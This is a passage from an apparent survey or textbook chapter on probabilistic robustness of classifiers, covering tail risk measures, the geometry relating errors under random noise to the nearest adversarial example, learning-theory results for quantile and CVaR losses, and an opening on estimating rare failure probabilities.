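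These are good reasons to measure a probability instead of asking whether any error exists. On their own, they don't justify a tail measure such as a quantile or CVaR, since average-case accuracy already gives the expected number of failures. A tail measure could be justified if, for example, a regulator wants to limit the risk to each patient and not just the average over patients, an attacker can keep retrying the same image, or the tester distrusts the assumed noise.

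How small an acceptable probability has to be depends on the number of uses. If p is one in a million and a system handles a billion inputs a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Language models already operate at this scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that they process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands. With one random answer per query, the probability of at least one failure among n queries is

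1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces a failure. At one in a million for every query, this is 0.1% for a test of 1,000 queries and practically 100% for a day of use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, likewise expect even rare worst-case behaviours to occur at such volumes.

A developer may be able to tolerate a thousand misfiled emails a day, but not a thousand usable recipes for a poison. To expect fewer than one failure a day, the developer needs p below one in a billion, and at that rate a million random trials would almost certainly produce no failures. Deliberate search may miss such failures too. The Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, warns that the input space may be too large to search thoroughly for catastrophic behaviour. Jones and colleagues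 add that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities. This is a reason to examine the tail across inputs, but not the tail across perturbations of one input.

### Who picks the noise?

The main objection to the intermediate measures, which also applies to the average, is that their values depend on a perturbation distribution that somebody chose. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* shows how much the choice matters by comparing uniform and Gaussian noise with noise from a small network trained to cause errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 16/255, counting only images that each network classifies correctly without noise.

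| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |

For ResNet-18, the failure rate is 2.79% under uniform noise and 23.71% under learned noise, more than eight times as high. The networks rank in the same order under uniform and Gaussian noise, but under learned noise ResNet-50 moves from third place to first and ResNet-18 from first to third.

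One reply is that the distribution need not accurately model the noise in use. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, it should reflect what the tester wants the model to withstand and give some probability to every perturbation of concern. The paper supports this with corruption training on CIFAR-10. A network trained on uniform noise about three times too large scored 88.1% on the smaller noise, against 92.4% for a network trained at the right size. The gap was wider when the training noise was too small. A network trained on the smaller noise scored 76.0% on the larger noise, against 89.9% for one trained at that size. Training can therefore still work fairly well when the guessed noise is too large, but a failure rate measured under the wrong noise can still be wrong.

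Zhao derives the distribution from the operational profile, the estimated distribution of inputs in use. This is feasible for the noise of a particular camera, which an engineer can measure, but much harder for weather or unfamiliar scenes.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes reporting the lowest score over a family of distributions, which replaces the choice of a distribution with the choice of a family. The paper proves that if the family includes every distribution on the perturbation set, this minimum equals adversarial accuracy, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on a single damaging perturbation. The search can also fail to reach the minimum. ResNet-18 scored 76.29% in the table, but 64.88% under another version of the learned noise, which depended only on the image's class.

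Defenders of intermediate measures can respond that the worst case also depends on the choice of perturbation set. The digit model that fell to 0% shows how much this choice matters. But an intermediate measure also requires a distribution over the set and a parameter such as ρ or q, which a worst-case test does not need.

### Evidence that could contradict each position

If resistance to attack is strong evidence that a model will cope with unforeseen random changes, models with higher adversarial accuracy should make fewer errors in fog, with new cameras and under other conditions that nobody included in the perturbation set. The worst-case position would be weaker if these models did no better under those conditions, or if they gained less there than they lost in clean accuracy. A model with near-zero adversarial accuracy that withstood motivated attackers for years would also contradict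 the claim that failure inside a norm ball implies failure against realistic attacks.

Supporters of average-case measures should expect accuracy under realistic noise to predict how often a model fails in use. They would be wrong if two models with the same average-case accuracy consistently failed at different rates in the same service, for instance because its users search for errors.

The middle position has to predict something that both extremes miss. If two models have equal average-case and adversarial accuracy, the one with the better tail score should fail less often in use, or at least cause less harm. It should also keep the better score when one plausible noise distribution is replaced with another. The four networks above give mixed evidence on this second point, because their ranking is stable under two standard kinds of noise but changes under the learned one. AutoAttack,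 however, cannot rank them because all four score practically zero.

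## How errors in random noise are related to the nearest error

The images a classifier gets wrong form a region in the space of all possible images. Random testing measures how often noise moves a photograph into that region, while an attack searches for the point in the region nearest to the photograph. If the region has a flat edge, either result determines the other exactly. Distances in this section are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

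### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary between "ship" and the other answers is a flat plane at distance d from the photograph, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Movement parallel to a plane never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. The model errs when this number exceeds d, so for an error rate p below one half

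p = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = σ · |Φ⁻¹(p)|

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example with σ = 0.1. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself is much longer, because it adds up over all the colour values: its typical length is σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The model thus withstands 99% of random perturbations of length 5.5 but has an error about 24 times closer.

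| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance d to the nearest error. This is because the tail of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shrinks roughly like e^(−d²/2σ²), so a small increase in distance removes most of the remaining errors. For the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noise sample, the error rate would have to be about 10^−669. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate must fall below 10^−15 before the nearest error is more than 5 away.

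A flat boundary could also produce the large gap that Robey and colleagues measured between uniform noise and PGD. The distance that uniform noise of radius 8/255 moves an image towards such a boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so fewer than 1% of noisy copies cross a boundary more than 0.042 away. An attack of the same radius can move the image about 1.39 towards the boundary, if the components of the boundary's normal vector are distributed like random Gaussian draws. An image between these two distances from the boundary therefore fails under attack but survives more than 99% of random perturbations.

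### Attacks confined to a few random directions

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied a "semi-random" regime between random noise and worst-case perturbation. They pick m directions at random and search all combinations of them for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. With m = 1 the perturbation has a random direction, and with m = n the search is an ordinary attack.

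When the boundary is flat and the input has n dimensions, projecting the direction straight to the boundary onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, m/n of its squared length. The smallest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the boundary is therefore about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. Searching a random subspace with just 1% of the dimensions gives a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst case, which may still be too small to see. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found the factor √n for linear classifiers and fully random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels.

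The √(n/m) rule can also be used to compare worst-of-k with a gradient attack. The best of a million Gaussian draws gets about 4.9σ closer to a flat boundary. An attacker who can search m random directions with perturbations of the same typical length gets about σ√m closer, so 24 directions are enough to match a million draws.

For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar rule under a strict condition on curvature. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at its tightest point. For fully random noise on CIFAR-10, this radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. They could not measure the curvature of real networks directly, so they tested the rule's predictions. On 1,000 images for each of four networks, with subspaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the measured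 ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This is good evidence that the rule holds for mildly adversarial noise, but the measurements did not include single random directions, where the condition on curvature is strictest.

### What holds for a region of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality requires no flat boundary. As *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states it, if a region has probability Φ(a) under a standard Gaussian distribution, then the set of all points within distance η of the region has probability at least Φ(a + η). Setting η = −a makes this at least one half. For noise of standard deviation σ and an error rate p below one half, it follows that

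median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ σ · |Φ⁻¹(p)|

For any network with a 1% error rate on noisy copies of the ship image at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. If the decision boundary is flat, exactly half do.

The inequality limits the distance to the nearest error from a noisy copy of the photograph, but not from the clean photograph. For example, suppose a classifier errs exactly when the noise is longer than 5.7. About 1% of noise samples with σ = 0.1 are that long, so the error rate is again 1%. The noise in a typical noisy copy has length 5.5, and the copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean photograph is 5.7 from the nearest error.

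The clean photograph can also be much closer to an error than the flat-boundary formula predicts. If the errors form a flat sheet 0.01 away from the photograph and a few ten-millionths thick, noise with σ = 0.1 lands in it about once in a million draws. For that error rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.48.

Proving a similar limit for clean images requires an assumption about how they are distributed. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves such a result for synthetic data on a high-dimensional sphere, where the error rate on clean data limits the average distance to the nearest error. Three networks trained on this data, including one with 29 million parameters, showed a similar relationship between the two quantities. Photographs probably don't fill their space so evenly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that this geometry alone is unlikely to explain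 practical adversarial examples.

The same expression, σ|Φ⁻¹(p)|, also appears as a guarantee in randomized smoothing, where a new classifier returns the class the original network gives most often under Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that with two classes, no perturbation shorter than σ|Φ⁻¹(p)| can change this majority answer, where p is the share of noisy copies that get the minority answer. Here a flat boundary is the worst case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the guarantee, which depends only on p, σ and the size of the perturbation, not on the network's architecture. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original network may still have an error right next to the photograph.

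### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula works for clean photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with Gaussian noise training, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the distances were close to the predicted 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

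They also made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit. So at a given error rate in noise, the errors could not be much farther from the noisy images than they were.

For a single image, the distance to the nearest error can differ considerably from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024.

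Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested the gap from the other direction. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks to tell two classes apart, found a perturbation that fooled the network for about 90% of the test images, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. At twice the length of the successful attack, at least one random perturbation caused an error for only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. (These are medians over nine pairs of classes.)

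The last figure is far higher than a flat boundary allows. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with probability at most one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should succeed for at most 0.02% of images. But their attack searched along only one gradient direction and may have missed closer errors. If the nearest error were at 60% of the distance they found, a flat boundary would give about one error in 2,000 tries. The probability is so sensitive to distance that a moderate mistake in measuring it makes the prediction wrong by a factor of thousands.

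Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If two classes have no margin between them, typical points in high dimensions lie extremely close to the boundary, and the error rate under random noise does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows.

### Where the link breaks

A network can become more robust to attack but less robust to noise. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a model to classify handwritten digits, and it seems to have learned to threshold its input, which removes small changes to a pixel but not larger ones. Ford and colleagues found that it classified 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. When random pixels turned black, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model.

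Good accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. An appendix to *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels an image at random if a second model assigns it a low probability. By the paper's calculation, this classifier is right on about 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of images with small random perturbations.

Training on one type of noise can also produce a model that performs poorly on most other corruptions. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it was 57% accurate on severe Gaussian noise. JPEG compression made almost no visible difference to the same noisy images but reduced the network's accuracy to 10%. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 and one trained adversarially. In the table below, the figures for shot noise, which imitates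 the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, are averages over five severities. Those for fog and low contrast are for the highest severity.

| Training | Shot noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, traced this pattern to spatial frequency. Noise changes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly change broad areas of light and dark. Both kinds of training make a network rely less on fine detail and more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs. But frequency does not fully explain the pattern. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

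### One cause or two?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. They support this with plots of two-dimensional slices through image space, several of which show an error from random noise and an error from PGD in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that appears to stop attacks but doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect.

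Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a network on ten common disturbances, including noise, blur and rotation, and divided its accuracy on disturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. This training raised the average ratio from 0.85 to 0.97 but left the ratio under PGD attacks practically unchanged, at 0.01. A network trained against PGD still averaged 0.85 on the common disturbances, as its ratio rose for Gaussian noise (from 0.81 to 0.95) but fell for contrast (from 0.87 to 0.75).

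These results conflict less than the two conclusions suggest. With a flat boundary, a large improvement on random noise moves the nearest error only slightly farther away, so a network can become very good at handling noise and still fail under almost every attack. The gain on Gaussian noise after adversarial training also fits Ford and colleagues' account. The loss on contrast does not fit it, which counts against any single cause for all disturbances.

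More recent work shows the same division. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes a method that injects noise into a network and bases the structure of that noise on how the network's activations respond to disturbed images. Gaussian noise was the only image disturbance that, when used to derive this structure, protected against attacks about as well as adversarial images did. Robustness to one everyday disturbance mostly did not carry over to others. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), adding Gaussian noise and a filter to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.6 points over the previous best, so noise still helps a little when combined with adversarial training.

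The shared-cause argument is therefore convincing for Gaussian noise and small perturbations, where one nearby boundary produces both kinds of error. It doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. Errors on clean images cannot be the whole reason, because *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses limits on adversarial accuracy that apply even to classifiers with no such errors. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class. Among ImageNet models on RobustBench, those with higher adversarial accuracy had regions that extended in fewer dimensions and lay farther from random images. This correlation across a selection of models does not establish the cause.

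For flat boundaries and Gaussian noise, choosing a tolerance is equivalent to choosing a Euclidean radius. At σ = 0.1, a tolerance of ρ = 0.05 corresponds to a radius of 0.16, while a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a tolerance of about three in ten million, which is too small to check with 100 random draws per image. Intermediate measures add information only to the extent that real boundaries curve or errors form thin regions. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) shows that networks do differ in how densely adversarial directions surround an image.

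## What has been proved about learning under the intermediate definitions

Robey and colleagues used the link between tolerance and distance for a flat boundary to prove how much accuracy a classifier must give up to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Other researchers have studied the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, how many training examples a classifier needs, and whether a best classifier exists.

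### The cost in accuracy for two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues considered an idealized problem with two classes. Each input is a list of n numbers, and the classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier's boundary must be flat. The perturbation set is a Euclidean ball whose radius R is less than the length of μ, and the noise is uniform over the ball.

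A flat boundary that passes through such a ball cuts off a spherical cap. Let v(ρ) be the distance from the ball's centre to a plane that cuts off a share ρ of its volume. An input then passes at tolerance ρ if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least v(ρ) away from it. If the two classes are equally common, the best boundary lies halfway between them, and the share of inputs that fail is

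Φ(−(‖μ‖ − v(ρ)))

At ρ = 0 the whole ball has to stay on the correct side, so v(0) = R. At ρ = 1/2 the plane may pass through the centre, so v = 0 and the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Between these values, v(ρ) is surprisingly small in high dimensions. Most of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, because a random point's distance from that plane has a standard deviation of only about R/√n. Therefore

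v(ρ) ≈ R · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n

For any fixed ρ above 0, the extra error shrinks like 1/√n as the dimension grows, but at ρ = 0 it stays constant. The table shows the share of inputs that fail when ‖μ‖ = 2 and R = 1.

| Requirement | n = 100 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without noise | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| ρ = 0.01 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| ρ = one in a million | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| ρ = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at ρ = 0. In any particular dimension, however, the failure rate changes smoothly with ρ over many orders of magnitude. With n = 3,072, v(ρ) reaches half of R only when the tolerance is about 10^−194.

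The result also depends on keeping R fixed as n grows, which shrinks the noise in each coordinate. If the noise in each coordinate stays the same size, R grows like √n and v(ρ) stays constant. The penalty for tolerance then vanishes only if the classes also move further apart.

Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the model predicts a number as θ·x. A worst-case perturbation shifts the prediction by R‖θ‖, but a random one typically shifts it by only about R‖θ‖/√n. Both results show that a model can be robust to most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy. They concern linear models and Gaussian data, however, and don't establish the same for photographs and deep networks.

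### A ceiling for any classifier

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, dropped the restriction to flat boundaries. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes errors on them. The rate of these errors is the Bayes error. Requiring robustness raises the minimum error rate further, because a classifier cannot give two nearby inputs different answers while keeping its answer constant throughout a large neighbourhood of each.

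In their definition, an input counts as robust if the classifier labels it correctly and gives at most a share ρ of its noisy copies a different answer, with ρ below 1/2. Zhang and Sun proved that accuracy under this definition can never exceed the best possible adversarial accuracy at a smaller radius. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius R, the smaller radius is

R · (1 − (2ρ)^(1/n))

The reason is that two images with different labels can both pass only if their noise balls overlap little. Suppose a ship and a truck both pass. Wherever their noise balls overlap, the classifier's answer is wrong for at least one of them. Errors can make up at most a share ρ of each image's ball, so the overlap is at most a share 2ρ of a ball. The two images are therefore far enough apart that the balls of the smaller radius around them do not overlap, and some classifier can answer "ship" throughout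 one small ball and "truck" throughout the other.

For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, the smaller radius is about 0.0005 times R when ρ = 0.1 and 0.004 times R when ρ is one in a million. If R is 8/255, both radii are far below one step on the pixel scale. The theorem therefore imposes almost no limit beyond the Bayes error in high dimensions. The ceiling never falls as ρ increases, and it always lies between the ceilings for adversarial and clean accuracy.

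At a radius of 2/255 and ρ = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network trained on CVaR scored 90.63%, and Zhang and Sun estimated the ceiling to be only 0.2 points higher. This estimate is probably too low, because Robey and colleagues had reported a quantile accuracy of 91.45% at the same tolerance and a radius four times as large, although their definition differs slightly. The inequality between the two kinds of accuracy is a theorem, but any number it gives for CIFAR-10 depends on an estimate of how ambiguous the photographs are. The same caution applies to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded Due to Bayes Errors* (2024), which puts the ceiling for proven adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method of 2023.

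### How many examples a learner needs

A classifier that does well on its training examples may still do badly on new inputs, especially if the learner chose it from a very flexible set of classifiers. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer 1 for all numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

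In ordinary classification, a set of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that, with enough examples, the learner almost always finds a classifier whose error rate is within any chosen margin of the best in the set, whatever the distribution of the data. For a robust loss, the relevant patterns are the passes and failures that the classifiers can produce, and these can be much richer than the patterns of labels.

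Robey and colleagues constructed a set of classifiers that illustrates this. They fix a threshold ρ₀ below 1/2 and take m inputs with non-overlapping noise balls, where m is about log₂(1/ρ₀). For every list of m zeros and ones, the set contains one classifier, which outputs 1 everywhere except in a tiny region of each ball whose entry in the list is a one. The regions of different classifiers never overlap. If the correct label is always 1, the worst-case losses on the m inputs match the list, so all 2^m patterns of failure occur. At a tolerance of ρ₀ or more, the regions are too small to count, so every classifier has the same loss on every input.

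They conclude from this that the number of examples grows like log(1/ρ₀) at ρ = 0 but stays constant for tolerances between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The difference is modest in this example, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. The way the tolerance helps is also rather trivial, because it removes the learner's need to choose between hypotheses.

The log(1/ρ₀) figure is best read as the number of examples needed for the training loss to be close to the true loss for all the classifiers at once. Finding a good classifier is much easier here, because the classifier that corresponds to a list of zeros answers 1 everywhere and is optimal even at ρ = 0. A learner who knows the set could choose that classifier without seeing any data.

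### The quantile's jump makes learning harder

Robey and colleagues state more generally in their introduction that probabilistically robust learning needs only as many examples as ordinary learning. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) proved that this does not hold for every set of classifiers. For each tolerance ρ below 1, they constructed a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the quantile loss. A proper learner always returns a classifier from the set it was given, as neural network training does when it adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture. The counterexample works even with uniform noise in ordinary balls.

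Raman and colleagues adapted a construction that Montasser and colleagues published in 2019 for the worst case. All the classifiers output 0 in a common region that fills exactly the tolerated fraction ρ of each ball. Each classifier also outputs 0 in tiny regions of its own in some of the balls, which pushes its failure probability in those balls just above ρ. Almost identical classifiers can therefore have completely different patterns of failure.

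The proof that proper learners can fail uses 3m inputs and keeps only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The data come from 2m of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier in the set passes on all of them. The learner sees m examples and must return a classifier with m failures, without knowing which of the unseen inputs belong to the data. At best it places all the failures on unseen inputs, and on average at least half of them still fall on the data. The expected loss is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4, even though a classifier in the set has zero loss, so the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such sets for every m gives a set that a proper learner cannot learn with any number of examples.

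The quantile loss causes this difficulty because it jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss is a function of p(x) with limited slope, every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension is properly learnable by minimizing the training loss. Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers can fit random labels. Averaging a classifier's outputs over noise cannot increase this complexity, and applying a function with slope at most s multiplies it by at most a factor proportional to s. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows roughly as s².

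| Measure for right-or-wrong answers | Steepest slope |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 20 |
| Worst-of-k, k = 100 | 100 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | about 2,200 |
| Intermediate-q loss, q = 10 | infinite at p = 0 |
| Quantile loss | jump at p = ρ |

By this bound, CVaR at 5% therefore needs up to about 400 times as many examples as the average. The bound does not directly cover the intermediate-q loss. That loss is also learnable, though with a much worse bound, because functions with a finite slope can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They cannot approximate the quantile in this way because it has a jump.

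A learner can still use the quantile if it trains at a stricter tolerance, ρ*, than the tolerance ρ at which it is evaluated. Raman and colleagues proved that if it minimizes the training loss at ρ*, its loss at ρ will be almost as low as the best achievable loss at ρ*. The proof places a ramp between the two steps, rising from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ, so its slope is 1/(ρ − ρ*). At ρ = 0.05, the slope is 25 for ρ* = 0.01 and 100 for ρ* = 0.04, and the steeper ramp requires about 16 times as many examples.

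The same argument works when ρ* is 0 and the learner minimizes the worst-case training loss. With enough examples, its quantile loss at ρ will be nearly as low as the lowest adversarial loss of any classifier it can choose from. This holds for any fixed noise distribution on the perturbation set, and the learner doesn't need to know the distribution. The result gives some theoretical support for using adversarial training to obtain probabilistic robustness. But the guarantee requires the learner to find the true minimum, and it is weak if all the available classifiers have a high adversarial loss.

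### Does a best classifier exist?

These results compare a learner's loss with the lowest loss that classifiers can approach. Bungert and colleagues asked whether any classifier reaches that loss when all possible regions are allowed. They could not prove that one does for the quantile with classifiers that answer only 0 or 1.

Two data points from different classes whose noise balls overlap illustrate the difficulty. The tolerance lets each point fail on up to 90% of the overlap. If a classifier divides the overlap into stripes, with about half the area for each answer, both points pass. Finer stripes also work, but in the limit they become a uniform grey, which is no longer a classifier with two answers. Rounding the grey to one answer assigns the whole overlap to one class, so the point from the other class fails. Good classifiers still exist in this example, but the usual method of proof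 fails because it takes such a limit and then rounds it.

Bungert and colleagues proved that an optimal classifier exists in two other cases. In the first, Ψ, the function applied to the failure probability, is concave and never decreases. Rounding the limit at nearly any threshold then gives an optimal classifier. This case includes CVaR for right-or-wrong answers. In the second, the classifier may return any value between 0 and 1, as a neural network does before its answer is rounded. An optimal classifier then exists even for the quantile, provided that the set of permitted classifiers contains its limits.

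### Robustness as a penalty on the boundary

Their corrected definition, which counts every image misclassified without noise as a failure, makes the robust loss a sum of two parts:

robust loss = clean error + boundary penalty

When the quantile is used, the penalty is the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly without noise but mislabels under more than a share ρ of perturbations. Only inputs near the decision boundary contribute, so Bungert and colleagues interpret the penalty as a generalized perimeter. The penalty is zero for a classifier that gives every input the same label, since it has no boundary, and high for one with a long, winding boundary through dense data.

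For a fixed, smooth boundary and noise whose radius shrinks to zero, they proved that the penalty divided by the radius approaches a constant times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of data along it. The same holds for adversarial training, and when the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball, only the constant differs. The constant is 1 for adversarial training. For the quantile, it is v(ρ)/R, the relative height of the spherical cap in Robey and colleagues' Gaussian problem. With 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, the constant is about 0.042 for the quantile and 0.048 for CVaR, so both measures penalize the boundary in the same way as adversarial training, but only about a twentieth as strongly. At ρ = 1/2 or above, the quantile's constant is zero, while CVaR's is still positive.

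This result does not show that the best classifiers under the different definitions become alike for small noise. Proving that would require a stronger form of convergence, which Bungert and colleagues left for future work.

### What happens at the two ends

For CVaR with right-or-wrong answers, Bungert and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable loss approaches the lowest achievable adversarial loss as ρ goes to 0. The proof covers uniform noise in a ball and allows any classifier. But the best classifiers need not approach an adversarially robust one.

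The counterexample has three data points on a line. The left and middle points have label 0 and make up 40% and 20% of the data, and the right point has label 1 and makes up the other 40%. The left and middle points are closer together than the noise radius, and the balls of that radius around the middle and right points overlap. The best adversarial loss is 20%, because any classifier must make an error in one of the overlapping balls, and the middle point has less weight than the right one. Another classifier answers 1 throughout the right point's ball and at the exact position of the middle point, and 0 everywhere else. Its CVaR loss is also 20% at every tolerance, because random noise around the left point never hits one exact position. But an attacker can move the left point to that position, so the classifier's adversarial loss is 60%.

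The problem disappears if the noise sometimes moves an input exactly onto another data point within the radius. With noise that is half uniform and half drawn from nearby data, limits of the best classifiers are also optimal for adversarial loss, apart from differences on a set of probability zero.

Only the corrected definition leads back to ordinary training if ρ in min(p/ρ, 1) is treated as a purely formal parameter and grows beyond 1. Its boundary penalty then disappears, leaving only the clean error. Under the original definition, the loss equals the average-case error at ρ = 1 and then shrinks to zero for every classifier, so it never equals the clean error.

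In practice, the correction did not clearly reduce the errors that motivated it. Bungert and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 images that a CVaR-trained network misclassified and made 100 noisy copies of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network got all 100 copies wrong, but for some it got most of them right. A network trained with the corrected definition still had such images, and there was no strong evidence that it had fewer. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which estimates CVaR from a limited number of random samples.

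### How the theorems fit together

A tolerance can make learning easier for one set of classifiers and leave it impossible for another, so the results of Robey and colleagues and Raman and colleagues are compatible. Robey and colleagues choose the tolerance and then construct classifiers whose errors stay below it, which can be learned from a constant number of examples. Raman and colleagues also start from the tolerance, but their unlearnable sets contain classifiers whose failure probabilities lie right at it.

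The restriction to proper learners matters just as much. In Raman and colleagues' construction, a learner that may return a classifier from outside the set can answer 1 everywhere and make no errors. For the worst case, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds on the number of examples as exponential in the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) then proved that adversarially robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, for any perturbation set. Since proper learners can fail at ρ = 0, a learner that achieves this must sometimes go outside the set of classifiers. Intermediate measures therefore have no general advantage over the worst case in the number of examples required, but they can have one for proper learners.

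The ceiling requires only that some classifier make no errors in Zhang and Sun's small balls, and this need not be the classifier that passed the probabilistic test. The error-free balls are therefore compatible with Bungert and colleagues' examples, in which isolated errors do not count under random noise. A network with high quantile accuracy may still have adversarial examples, even extremely close to its inputs.

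The results favour CVaR over the quantile because of the quantile's jump, which allows almost identical classifiers to have very different losses. This makes proper learners fail, and the jump also blocks the proof that a best classifier exists. CVaR replaces the jump with a ramp and avoids both problems, but its bound on the number of examples grows like 1/ρ². At a tolerance of one in a million, that factor is a trillion, so the guarantee is of little use for the very rare failures that matter most in heavily used systems.

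## Estimating small failure probabilities

Random sampling measures common failures well, but it is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in a million inputs unless the sample is very large. Researchers have therefore developed methods that deliberately sample failures more often and then correct the estimate for that bias, and others that bound the failure probability without sampling.

### How many random draws a rare failure needs

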